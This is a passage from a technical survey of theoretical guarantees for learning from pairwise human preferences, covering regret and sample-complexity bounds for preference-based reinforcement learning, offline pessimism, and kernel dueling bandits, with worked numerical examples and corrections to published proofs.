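The proof's bound on the reward error needs two repairs. First, it assumes that the squared gap between two preference probabilities is at least 1/κ times the squared gap between the corresponding reward differences, but a slope of at least 1/κ guarantees only a factor of 1/κ². With H = 10, for example, reward differences of 9 and 10 give probabilities that differ by 0.00008, and the square of this is about 7,500 times smaller than the claimed lower bound of 1/κ. As written, the proof therefore gives a factor of κ where the theorem has √κ. Second, κ covers only reward differences between −H and H, while fitted weights of norm B can predict differences of up to 2B, where the logistic curve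 may be far flatter.

Both problems can be solved under the BTL model. The learner can restrict its fit to weights that give every state-action pair a reward between 0 and 1, then use a confidence bound based directly on the likelihood. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses such a bound. It has a factor of √κ, so the order of the bound in Theorem 4.2 does not change.

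### Regret against comparisons

The threshold ε controls how often the learner asks for a comparison. For two trajectories with feature difference x, two draws of the reward weights give gaps in total reward that differ by 2σ_r‖x‖/√π on average. This formula makes it unnecessary to estimate the average from many draws, the method Wu and Sun suggest. If the learner doesn't ask, the average is at most ε, so the error in the predicted gap is at most of order ε√d. This gives the first term of the regret bound.

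The bound on the number of comparisons comes from the same kind of sum as in the proof for LPbRL. With each ‖x‖² capped at 1, the sum over all comparisons is at most about 2d log(1 + 4T/λ). Every comparison has ‖x‖² above πε²/(4σ_r²), so there are at most about dσ_r²/ε² comparisons. Since σ_r is of order γ√d, this is d²γ²/ε², which is smaller than the d⁴γ⁴/ε² in the theorem. The theorem's bound is larger because Wu and Sun use a cruder inequality.

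If ε = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2, regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons is of order T^(2β), leaving out everything but T. For a million rounds:

| β | Order of regret | Order of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

No algorithm can improve how the trade-off between regret and number of comparisons scales with T. Wu and Sun cite a 2023 result for contextual dueling bandits, which have one-step episodes. Sekhari and colleagues proved that every algorithm has regret of order at least √T on some problem. They also proved that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order T^(1−β) on every problem, then it needs on the order of T^(2β) comparisons on some problem.

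Suppose one of two actions is better by T^(−β). A learner needs about 1/(T^(−β))² = T^(2β) noisy comparisons to find out which. If it makes far fewer, it can do little better than guess, and a wrong guess adds T^(−β) to the regret in each round, or T^(1−β) over T rounds.

The lower bound matches only the powers of T. Wu and Sun acknowledge that their dependence on d and H may be loose.

### What the bound means in numbers

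Take the tabular example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps again, so that d = 50. Rewards of up to 1 give a weight vector of norm up to √50 = 7.1. Visit counts can have norm 10, so scaling the features down by 10 scales the weights up to B = 70.7. With κ = 22,028, γ is 164.4. If the learner asks often enough to make the first term negligible, the bound is about

6.5 × 10⁹ √T + 3.9 × 10²⁶.

Regret can never exceed 2HT = 20T, because Wu and Sun define it as the sum of both policies' shortfalls. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem's bound improves on this trivial one only after about 2 × 10²⁵ rounds, which would take a simulator about 600 million years at a billion rounds per second.

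| Version of the bound | Rounds needed to beat the trivial limit |
|---|---|
| Full bound | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| κ set to zero | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| √T term only | 10¹⁷ |

The exponential factor κ is therefore not the main problem. Even with κ set to zero, γ equals B, which is H√d in a tabular MDP, and the last term of the bound becomes d¹⁰H^(17/2). The garden, with four state-action pairs and two steps, needs about 200 million rounds.

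The theorem's value of α_U is just as extreme. Until the learner has visited a state-action pair about 8 × 10¹⁵ times at the same step of the episode, it ignores its estimate of what follows and assumes that the maximum possible reward will follow. While every pair is below that number, the learner picks the action with the highest noisy immediate reward, without planning ahead. The proof counts about 92 million units of regret for each truncated step, although the regret of a whole round is at most 20, so much of the last term comes from the method of proof.

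Theorem 4.2 shows that a learner can achieve regret of order √T with polynomial running time, but it gives no realistic estimate of how many rounds or comparisons the learner needs. Wu and Sun report no experiments, so they give no evidence of how PR-LSVI performs with less noise and a higher truncation threshold.

### Improvements since 2023

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the dependence on dimension from d³ to d^(3/2). Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), fits the reward weights, adds normal noise shaped by M, and compares the new policy with the previous one, much like PR-LSVI. It plans by calling an oracle that returns a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Regret is of order √(κd³T), and the transitions need not be linear.

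The oracle accounts for much of the improvement. In every round, it must return a policy whose value is within 1/√T of optimal for the sampled reward. If the transitions are known, this takes only computation. If they are unknown, a standard procedure needs on the order of T episodes to reach that accuracy, and these episodes are not included in the regret bound. Exploring once for all possible rewards would take fewer episodes, but they would also add regret.

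The two papers also define κ differently. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take the largest inverse slope over every weight vector of bounded norm, including vectors that predict impossible rewards. In the tabular example, this κ is about 10⁶¹ instead of 22,028. Restricting the fit to rewards between 0 and 1 solves this problem as well, but a factor of √κ, which is still exponential in H, remains. (They also describe PR-LSVI as model-based and as lacking a way to select comparisons. It never estimates the transition probabilities, and step 6 is a selection rule.)

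The table compares the leading terms for the same example, without constants, logarithms or lower-order terms. The figure for RPO uses κ = 22,028.

| Work | What the learner receives | Multiple of √T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Every reward | d^(3/2)H² | 35,000 |
| Cassel and colleagues | Total reward of each episode | d^(5/2)H^(7/2) | 56 million |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Comparisons and a planning oracle | √κ d^(3/2) | 52,000 |
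| Wu and Sun | Comparisons | d³H^(5/2)γ | 6.5 billion |

Bounds for learners that observe total rewards have improved further in tabular MDPs. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves regret of order H³S√(AT) with unknown transitions, even if the rewards change between episodes. In the example, this is about 22,000√T, which falls below the trivial limit after about 5 million episodes. The result doesn't transfer directly to comparisons, which are less informative than total rewards, but it suggests that learning from feedback on whole episodes need not take an astronomical number of rounds.

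Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also make comparisons easier to collect. A second version of RPO gathers pairs of trajectories without requesting comparisons until the determinant of M, calculated as if every pair had been compared, has grown by a fixed factor. It then sends out the most informative pairs together, so that several people can judge them in parallel. If the factor is 2, a million rounds in the tabular example need only about 1,000 batches. The regret bound increases by a constant factor.

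They tested three versions of RPO on a simulated task in which a cart must balance a pole, with answers generated from the true reward. They replaced the oracle with PPO, a widely used policy-optimisation method that lacks the oracle's guarantee. All three versions performed about as well as a standard algorithm that received the true reward. The version that selected informative pairs did best and needed far fewer comparisons. The result is encouraging for randomised exploration, but one simple task with simulated answers is limited evidence.

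In May 2026, Pavlovic and colleagues still cited Wu and Sun for the first computationally efficient algorithm in linear MDPs and described its regret as near-optimal. The bound is near-optimal in T, but it exceeds the lower bound of order d√T by a factor of d², even before counting γ.

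## Guarantees for finding one good policy and for fixed data

If the garden machine trains in a simulator, low regret hardly matters, and the learner can run bad policies whenever they are informative. Several papers therefore aim only for a near-optimal final policy. Others study a learner that has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more.

### Duels between actions

Xu and colleagues avoid estimating rewards. Their algorithms use a dueling bandit method, which solves the one-step problem by repeatedly picking two options, observing which one wins, and eventually returning an option close to the best.

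PPS (Preference-based Policy Search) assumes a simulator that can start in any state. It works backwards, like value iteration:

1. At the last step, the learner runs a dueling bandit over the actions in each state and records the winning action.
2. It moves back one step. To compare two actions in a state, it starts one trajectory with each action, follows the recorded winners to the end of the episode, and asks which partial trajectory is better.
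3. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

The garden bed is dry and two steps remain. In one trajectory the learner waters and then waits, and in the other it waits twice. Under the BTL model, the trajectory with watering wins about 63% of these comparisons, so the learner records watering.

An error of ε/H in each state adds up to at most ε over an episode. PPS therefore needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, and H times as many simulator steps. Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that the best expected total is at most 1, and they count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so 10 states at each of 10 steps give S = 100. With 5 actions, reaching ε = 0.1 then takes about 5 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

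Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state by acting in the environment. PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search) sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on that reward. Each arrival provides one trajectory for the current duel. If no policy reaches a state often, that state may get few duels, but mistakes there have little effect on the final policy's value. The number of comparisons is still of order H²SA/ε², while the lower bound is of order SA/ε².

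A variant of PEPS uses more comparisons to reduce the number of environment steps. The saving only appears at very small ε, because both step bounds contain an exploration term of S⁴AH³/ε. In the example, this term is 5 × 10¹² steps, at least 100 times the term that the variant improves, so the variant would need ten times as many comparisons and barely reduce the total number of steps.

These bounds do not contain κ, since the learner only has to find out which action wins more often, not how much more reward it earns. They instead assume that if one policy's value from some state is higher than another's by v, it wins a comparison between them with probability at least 1/2 + C₀v. The number of comparisons is proportional to 1/C₀². Under the BTL model with deterministic transitions, C₀ is about 1/2 even at H = 10, where κ is 22,028.

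With random transitions, the assumption can fail. Suppose one policy earns a total of 10 with probability 0.15 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 1. The first policy has the higher mean, 1.5, but under the BTL model it wins only 38% of comparisons, so a dueling bandit would choose the worse policy. Xu and colleagues prove that three policies can beat one another in a cycle even with noiseless answers. Their assumption holds for a linear link function. They also mention the BTL model, but the assumption holds there only if the formula applies to the values of policies rather than to the totals of single trajectories.

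In experiments, PEPS found better policies than DPS and EPMC in a small grid world and in random MDPs with 20 states. DPS is designed for low regret, so comparing only the final policies gives PEPS an advantage.

### Choosing every comparison in advance

PEPS needs a person on hand throughout, because each answer affects the next duel. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the trajectories before anyone compares them. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four stages:

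1. The learner explores without feedback until it has an accurate model of the transitions.
2. It uses the model to calculate the expected features of each policy. It then selects n pairs of policies one after another, each time taking the pair whose difference in expected features is most uncertain.
3. It runs each pair once and sends all n pairs of trajectories to people.
4. It fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and returns the best policy for those weights.

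Stage 2 uses LPbRL's selection rule without the elimination test. The learner can apply this rule before seeing any answers because the uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x) depends only on which pairs it compares. Many people can then judge trajectories in parallel. The learner can also reuse the same trajectories for a different reward function that is linear in the same features.

If we treat H and the norm bounds as constants, REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, while the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² by Zhan and colleagues' count. The difference is large when d is small and the environment has many states. In the tabular example with 10 states per step, 5 actions and d = 50, S²Ad is 25,000, but κ²d² is about 1.2 trillion if κ is 22,028, so REGIME saves almost nothing. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is about 5, and REGIME reduces the count from about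 90,000/ε² to 65,000/ε².

Choosing pairs in advance also has a drawback. The learner knows nothing yet about quality, so it cannot choose pairs whose members are similar in quality. The rule favours pairs with very different features, and a person's answer may be almost certain beforehand for many of them.

REGIME also covers non-tabular models. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in features that the learner does not know, and existing exploration methods can learn them accurately enough for stage 1. In a linear MDP, learning the whole transition model could require data that grow with the number of states, so Zhan and colleagues estimate only the expected features. If an artificial reward equals one feature at step h and zero at every other step, its expected total is the expected value of that feature at step h, which the learner can therefore estimate by least squares.

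For linear MDPs, this exploration takes on the order of d⁵ log N/ε² trajectories, ignoring factors of H. N is the covering number of the policy class, the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them. For the class Zhan and colleagues use, log N is proportional to d, so the total is about d⁶/ε² trajectories. The number of comparisons is still κ²d²/ε².

They give no efficient method for finding the pairs in stage 2. Value iteration cannot find them, for the same reason it cannot find LPbRL's pairs.

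A variant reduces κ by asking people to compare two actions in the same state, assuming that the best decisions follow each one. The exponential in κ then depends on how much value a single wrong action can lose, not on the largest total reward. In the garden, κ falls from 9.5 to 4.3, and the reduction can be far greater in long episodes. However, people have to know how well the best policy would do after each action.

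### Learning without a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) returns to duels between actions and averages over trajectories to reduce the effect of luck. Its algorithm, BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling), shows a person two batches of M trajectories, and the person always names the batch with the higher average reward.

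Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while another always leads to a reward of 1. The mean rewards are 1.81 and 1, but the better action wins only 10% of comparisons between single trajectories. In comparisons between batches of M trajectories, with M up to 90, one large reward is enough to win, so the better action wins with probability 1 − 0.9^M. This is 34% for M = 4, 52% for M = 7 and 88% for M = 20. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a similar problem, BSAD settled on a suboptimal policy with batches of 2 and 4 and found the best one with larger batches.

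Batches of order D²/Δ² are provably always large enough, where D is the largest possible total reward and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other action in the same state.

Like PEPS, BSAD works backwards from the last step. It is model-free, which means that it never estimates the transition probabilities, and it explores in a way that visits all the states at the current step often enough. It moves back a step as soon as one action in every state has clearly beaten the others. With high probability it returns the exact optimal policy, after a number of episodes of order

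SA³H³M/(g²p²).

Here g is the smallest amount by which a best action's probability of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half. Each state has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it, and p is the smallest of these probabilities across states. The learner makes at most one query for every 2M episodes.

The bound depends on the particular MDP. It is small when good actions are easy to recognise, but can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. If no policy reaches some state more than once in 1,000 episodes, p² alone multiplies the bound by a million, even though a wrong action there might hardly matter. PEPS avoids this increase by accepting a near-optimal policy.

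Zhang and colleagues also turn BSAD into an algorithm with regret of order log T by following the learned policy once the search ends. This does not contradict the lower bound of order √T, because that bound is for the worst MDP at each T, and the constant in front of log T grows without limit as the gaps shrink.

They conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from observed rewards, but this relies on a very capable judge. If D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, D²/Δ² is 10,000, and nobody can reliably compare the averages of two batches of 10,000 trajectories.

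### Adding new comparisons to an old dataset

Developers often start with existing comparisons, perhaps from raters who judged carelessly or misunderstood the task. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe such a rater with two numbers: λ, which is larger for better-informed raters, and β, which is larger for more careful ones. The rater's reward weights are normally distributed around the true weights, with variance 1/λ² in each coordinate. The rater then follows the BTL model with reward differences multiplied by β. For a perceived difference of 0.6, the rater picks the trajectory that seems better 65% of the time if β is 1 and 95% if β is 5.

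PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning) is an algorithm for tabular MDPs with rewards that are linear in known features. It works much like DPS, but it builds its prior from the old dataset, and after T rounds it outputs the best policy for the most probable model.

Suppose that a policy learned from the old data alone is within ε of the best, except with probability δ₂. Agnihotri and colleagues bound the shortfall of PSPL's final policy by a quantity of order

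√((δ₂S²AH³ + SAH²ε²)/T),

ignoring logarithms. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 rounds. With a confidence level of 85%, their full formula gives about 20 if the old data are useless, which is more than the largest possible shortfall of 10. It gives about 2 if the old data yield a policy within 1 of the best with probability 99%. But in that case the old policy is already better than the bound guarantees, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 46,000 rounds.

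The result also needs a condition on the rater that its statement leaves out. As written, the bound tends to zero for every β and λ. But if β is 0, the rater's answers are coin flips and carry no information about the rewards. If λ is finite, even unlimited answers reveal only the rater's mistaken weights. In either case, the shortfall need not tend to zero.

A practical approximation of PSPL outperformed existing methods in simulated environments and on image generation.

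### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Offline learning is learning from a fixed dataset. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed it for linear rewards in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges, but that choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward can still fail.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between options A and B, and one comparison in which option C beat B. Maximum likelihood makes C's reward as high as the model allows, so the learner picks C based on a single comparison. An online learner would soon discover such a mistake by collecting more comparisons with C, which an offline learner can't do.

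The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose value has the highest lower confidence bound. The learner measures value relative to a reference policy because comparisons reveal only differences. The chosen policy's lower bound is at least as high as the best policy's, which is below the best policy's true value by at most twice the uncertainty about that value, so the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most the same amount. The data therefore need to cover the best policy well, but not every policy. With n comparisons, the bound on this shortfall is of order κ√(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is large if the data rarely vary in the direction that separates the best policy from the reference.

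Pessimism can also make planning easier. LPbRL maximises an uncertainty norm, which is hard, whereas a pessimistic learner subtracts such a norm from its objective. In a tabular MDP with known transitions, the pessimistic planning problem is convex in the policy's visit frequencies.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also study rankings of K options under the Plackett-Luce model. The person picks an option as best with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way. For K = 2 this is the BTL model. Splitting each ranking into pairs gives an estimate that converges, but using the likelihood of the whole ranking is more efficient on large datasets.

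### Coverage of trajectories and of actions

In an MDP, the data must also cover the states the best policy reaches. A common measure is the state-action coverage coefficient C. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that the best policy visits the pair to the probability that the data-collecting policy does. If the best policy always waters a dry bed at the first step and the data-collecting policy does so in a quarter of episodes, C is at least 4.

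Many analyses of preferences use the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Ren and Xie (2026) give an example in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Their environment has one state per step and two actions, which the data-collecting policy picks at random. The best policy takes one particular action at each step. Each of its actions appears in half of the data, so C is 2, but its whole trajectory appears on average once in 2^H episodes. The trajectory ratio is therefore 2^H, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

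Ren and Xie prove that learning from comparisons does not require the larger ratio if total reward is a sum over steps. Let g be the error in the estimated reward of each state-action pair, and G its sum along a trajectory. Then

(average of G under the best policy − average of G in the data)² ≤ HC × (variance of G in the data).

In the example, a large error in the best trajectory's total requires errors in the rewards of individual actions. Each action appears in half of the data, so those errors also affect many trajectories that people did compare. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and using the variance accounts for this because adding a constant to G changes neither side.

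The proof requires every trajectory to come from a single policy that ignores the past. Suppose a two-step dataset is an equal mix of trajectories from two policies, one that always takes action 1 and one that always takes action 0. Each action still appears in half of the data at each step. Suppose also that there are two possible reward functions. Under the first, action 1 earns 1 at the first step, action 0 earns 1 at the second, and the other choices earn 0. The second swaps the actions. Both recorded trajectories have a total reward of 1 under either function, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two functions, even though their best policies take opposite actions at each step. Data pooled from several policies, as real datasets often are, may therefore still need trajectory-level coverage.

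Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), repeats two steps:

1. It looks for rewards and values that make the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the data-collecting policy, while still fitting the answers and the Bellman equation reasonably well.
2. It shifts the policy towards actions with higher values under this pessimistic estimate.

The algorithm outputs one of the resulting policies at random. The guarantee assumes that the chosen function class contains the true rewards, can represent the values, and is closed under the Bellman operator for every candidate reward. With n pairs of trajectories and enough iterations, the shortfall is of order √κ H²√(C/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term.

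Even without the trajectory ratio, the bound still contains the exponential factor κ. With H = 10 and C = 2, the theorem requires about 880 million comparisons for a shortfall of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each trajectory came with a noisy measurement of its total reward, the same calculation would require only 20,000 trajectories. For such measurements, Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound of order H⁴/ε² trajectories when C is at most 2. They prove no lower bound for comparisons, so the factor of κ may be avoidable.

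The sum over steps is essential. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each trajectory gets a single success-or-failure label. If each step has one correct action and the data-collecting policy acts at random, only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds. They prove that every offline learner then needs on the order of 2^H trajectories, even though C is at most 2.

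### The guarantees side by side

The bounds below leave out constants and logarithms. The two bounds with n also leave out smaller terms.

| Work | Setting | Goal | Feedback | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Tabular | Policy within ε of the best | Comparisons of partial trajectories from the same state | H²SA/ε² comparisons | Polynomial time |
| Zhan and colleagues | Linear rewards; tabular, linear or low-rank transitions | Policy within ε of the best | Comparisons requested all at once | κ²d²/ε² comparisons | No efficient search for policy pairs |
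| Zhang and colleagues | Tabular | Exact best policy | Noiseless comparisons of batch averages | SA³H³M/(g²p²) episodes | Polynomial time |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Tabular, linear rewards | Small shortfall after T rounds | Old dataset and new comparisons | √((δ₂S²AH³ + SAH²ε²)/T) | Needs an approximate posterior |
| Zhu, Jordan and Jiao | Linear rewards | Small shortfall | Fixed comparisons or rankings | κ√(d/n) × coverage factor | Convex if tabular with known transitions |
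| Ren and Xie | General function classes | Small shortfall | Fixed comparisons, data from one policy | √κ H²√(C/n) | No running-time guarantee |

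## Kernel models when the learner compares single choices

Bounds that depend on the number of states or features are uninformative for a kernel model, where both can be infinite. But there are guarantees for learning kernel models from comparisons when there are no dynamics, meaning that each episode is a single choice.

Suppose a gardener can keep a bed at any moisture level x between 0 and 1. In each round the gardener prepares two beds, at levels x and x′, and a person picks the better one. Under the BTL model, x wins with probability σ(f(x) − f(x′)), where f is an unknown function with norm at most B in the RKHS of a known kernel. The regret of a round is the best value of f minus the average of f(x) and f(x′). Researchers call this problem preferential Bayesian optimisation, or a dueling bandit with kernels.

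### Matérn kernels and eigenvalue decay

The squared-exponential kernel generates only infinitely differentiable functions, which is a strong assumption about people's tastes. The Matérn family relaxes it through a smoothness parameter ν. Let r be the distance between two inputs divided by a length-scale. Two common members are

k = (1 + √3 r) e^(−√3 r) for ν = 1.5,

k = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r) for ν = 2.5.

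As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel e^(−r²/2). A function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.10 over a tenth of a length-scale under the squared-exponential kernel, compared with 0.13 for ν = 2.5 and 0.16 for ν = 1.5.

How hard a kernel is to learn depends on its eigenvalues. Under mild conditions, a kernel is an infinite sum

k(x, x′) = Σ γₘφₘ(x)φₘ(x′),

with eigenvalues γₘ in decreasing order and fixed eigenfunctions φₘ. Every function in the RKHS is then a sum of terms wₘ√γₘ φₘ, and its squared norm is Σ wₘ². The terms √γₘ φₘ act as features, and the later ones can contribute little to a function of bounded norm.

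For a Matérn kernel on d-dimensional inputs, the eigenvalues γₘ shrink like m^(−β_p), where β_p = 2ν/d + 1. With ν = 2.5 and d = 2, β_p is 3.5, and the tenth eigenvalue is about 0.0003 times the first. With ν = 1.5 and d = 6, β_p is 1.5, and the ratio is about 0.03. The eigenvalues of the squared-exponential kernel fall exponentially.

### Information gain in place of dimension

The information gain, the most that T observations can reveal about a function, is

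Γ(T) = the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/λ) over all choices of T inputs,

where K is the T × T matrix of kernel values between the inputs and λ > 0 is the regularisation parameter, which acts as the noise variance of the observations.

It can replace d because the linear proofs bound the sum of the learner's squared uncertainties by the log-determinant of I + Σ xₜxₜᵀ/λ. This matrix is d × d, so its log-determinant is at most of order d log T. But it has the same determinant as I + K/λ, where K is the T × T matrix of inner products of the xₜ. The size of K doesn't depend on the number of features, so the proof doesn't need that number.

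Γ(T) still has to grow more slowly than T. After T observations, the learner can distinguish the mth feature from noise only if Tγₘ is larger than about λ. For a Matérn kernel, this holds up to about m = T^(1/β_p), and Γ(T) has the same order, apart from logarithms. Kayal and colleagues write the same rate as T^(d/(2ν+d)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner can distinguish up to about 52 features after a million observations when ν = 2.5 and d = 2, and up to about 10,000 when ν = 1.5 and d = 6. The information gain is of order d log T for a linear kernel and log^(d+1) T for the squared-exponential kernel.

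### Turning comparisons into kernel regression

An answer depends on the difference h(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′), so the learner needs a kernel for pairs. The feature vector of a pair is the difference between the two choices' feature vectors, and the inner product of two such differences has four terms:

k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂).

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, call this the dueling kernel. They prove that h has the same norm as f if the eigenfunctions of k average to zero. This condition removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Without it, the norm of h is still at most that of f, and a regret bound needs only this inequality.

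Kayal and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the kernel on pairs are just twice those of k. Its information gain therefore grows at the same rate as for single choices, even though a pair has twice as many coordinates. For ν = 2.5 and d = 2, that rate is T^0.29, whereas an ordinary Matérn kernel on the four coordinates would have an information gain of order T^0.44.

The learner then fits h by the same regularised maximum likelihood as in linear models, with h(zᵢ) as the predicted difference for each compared pair zᵢ and ‖h‖² in the penalty. This kernel logistic regression is a search over an infinite-dimensional space, but the representer theorem reduces it to one number per comparison. By the reproducing property, any part of h that is orthogonal to the kernel functions centred at the observed pairs leaves the predictions unchanged and only increases the norm. The best fit is therefore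 a weighted sum of those kernel functions. The weight of pair i is (yᵢ − σ(h(zᵢ)))/λ, where yᵢ is 1 if the first choice won and 0 otherwise. The reduced problem is convex. (Both papers print its penalty as the sum of squared weights, but ‖h‖² also involves the kernel values between pairs.)

For example, take the squared-exponential kernel from the first section, under which moisture levels of 0.3 and 0.4 have a similarity of 0.78 and both have almost no similarity to 0.9. Suppose 0.3 beats 0.9 once, and λ = 1. The fitted model gives 0.3 a 66% chance of beating 0.9 again, and gives 0.4, which nobody has tested, a 65% chance of beating 0.9. A tabular model would give 0.4 a 50% chance.

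The uncertainty about a pair has the same formula as in Gaussian-process regression, with λκ as the noise variance. In the example, the variance for the pair (0.3, 0.9) starts at 2. One comparison reduces it to 1.5 if κ is 6, but only to 1.9998 if κ is 22,028.

### Three algorithms

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the group that developed PEPS) gave the first regret bound for this problem on continuous inputs. Its algorithm, POP-BO, keeps every function of norm at most B whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. It compares the previous round's choice with the new choice that could beat it by the largest margin under any of these functions. The search over functions is again infinite-dimensional, but a version of the representer theorem makes it convex for each candidate choice.

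MaxMinLCB, the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues, picks the pair to compare through a game between a leader and a follower. Both use the lower confidence bound on the probability that the leader's choice wins. The follower picks the rival that minimizes this bound, which is the one with the highest plausible chance of beating the leader's choice. The leader picks the choice whose bound is highest after the follower's reply.

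MR-LPF, by Kayal and colleagues, works in stages. Within each stage, it always compares the most uncertain pair of remaining choices, and at the end of the stage it eliminates choices that are unlikely to be the best.

The table omits logarithmic factors and takes Γ(T) to be of order T^(1/β_p). A regret bound with an exponent of 1 or more in T gives no guarantee, since regret always grows at most linearly in T.

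| Algorithm | Regret bound | Exponent of T, ν = 2.5, d = 2 | Exponent of T, ν = 1.5, d = 6 | Sublinear for Matérn kernels if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 0.96 | 1.25 | ν > d |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²Γ√T | 0.79 | 1.17 | ν > d/2 |
| MR-LPF | √(ΓT) | 0.64 | 0.83 | always |

Pásztor and colleagues describe their bound for Matérn kernels as sublinear without mentioning the condition ν > d/2.

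The POP-BO entry is Pásztor and colleagues' restatement of a theorem by Xu and colleagues. The theorem contains the covering number of the function class at approximation error ε, which Xu and colleagues set to 1/T. For Matérn kernels, the logarithm of the covering number then grows like Γ², not like Γ as Pásztor and colleagues say. The Γ² growth would raise the first exponent from 0.96 to 1.04. With ε = 1/√T, the logarithm grows like Γ and the theorem's other terms stay small enough for the restated bound to hold. Xu and colleagues' own rate for Matérn kernels relies on cruder estimates and requires ν > 6 when d = 2.

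The bound for MR-LPF shows that learning from comparisons can avoid the extra factor of about T^(1/4) that Xu and colleagues had relative to learning from numerical scores. They had considered the factor reasonable because a comparison contains less information than a score.

### How MR-LPF works

MR-LPF divides a budget of T comparisons into stages, which Kayal and colleagues call rounds. The first round has √T comparisons, and each later round has √(NT), where N is the length of the round before, until the budget runs out. With a budget of a million, the rounds have about 1,000, 31,600, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 comparisons.

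At the end of each stage, the learner fits h using only the answers from that stage. It eliminates x if, for some remaining x′, the upper confidence bound on the probability that x beats x′ is below one half. With high probability, this rule never eliminates the best choice.

The stage lengths lead directly to the regret bound. After a stage of N comparisons, the largest uncertainty about any remaining pair is of order √(Γ/N), because the learner always compared the most uncertain pair. Every surviving choice is therefore within about √(Γ/N) of the best. The next stage has √(NT) comparisons, so its regret is of order

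√(NT) × √(Γ/N) = √(ΓT).

There are only about log log T stages, and the first one adds at most √T/2.

The confidence intervals must also be narrow. MaxMinLCB chooses each pair using all earlier answers, so its intervals must allow for the dependence between the choices and the noise, which makes them wider by a factor of order √Γ. In MR-LPF, the uncertainty depends on which pairs the learner has compared but not on which choice won. Kayal and colleagues can therefore treat the pairs in a stage as if the learner had fixed them in advance. The intervals must then hold for all pairs at once, which adds a factor of √(log |X|) for a set X of choices. For a continuous set, the usual remedy is a fine grid, and the logarithm of its size is of order d log T.

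This extra √Γ also appears when the learner observes noisy scores, so it does not come from using comparisons. For noisy scores, *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports a worst-case bound of Γ√T for the standard optimistic algorithm, GP-UCB, and √(ΓT) for a later, more careful method.

### Where κ goes

Elimination also removes κ from the main bound. If the first stage is long enough, every remaining choice beats every other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. In that range the inverse slope of the logistic function is below 6, so the later stages can use 6 in place of κ.

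The first stage still depends on κ, however. The theorem holds only once T exceeds a threshold T₀, and the paper's formula for T₀ is at least of order 64κ⁴, even ignoring its logarithms and information gain. At κ = 22,028 this is about 10¹⁹ comparisons. If f varies little, κ is close to its minimum of 4 and the threshold is far lower, although the logarithms and information gain can still raise it into the millions.

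Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reduce the effect of κ on regret for linear rewards. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair that maximises the sum of the two estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. The best possible pair is the best choice compared with itself, where the slope of the logistic function is 1/4. A pair on a much flatter part of the curve must include a poor choice, so the proof can bound the effect of the flatness by regret that is already counted. For d features, regret is of order d√T + κd³. The first term matches the known lower bound. It exceeds the second after about κ²d⁴ comparisons, which is about 500 million × d⁴ at κ = 22,028.

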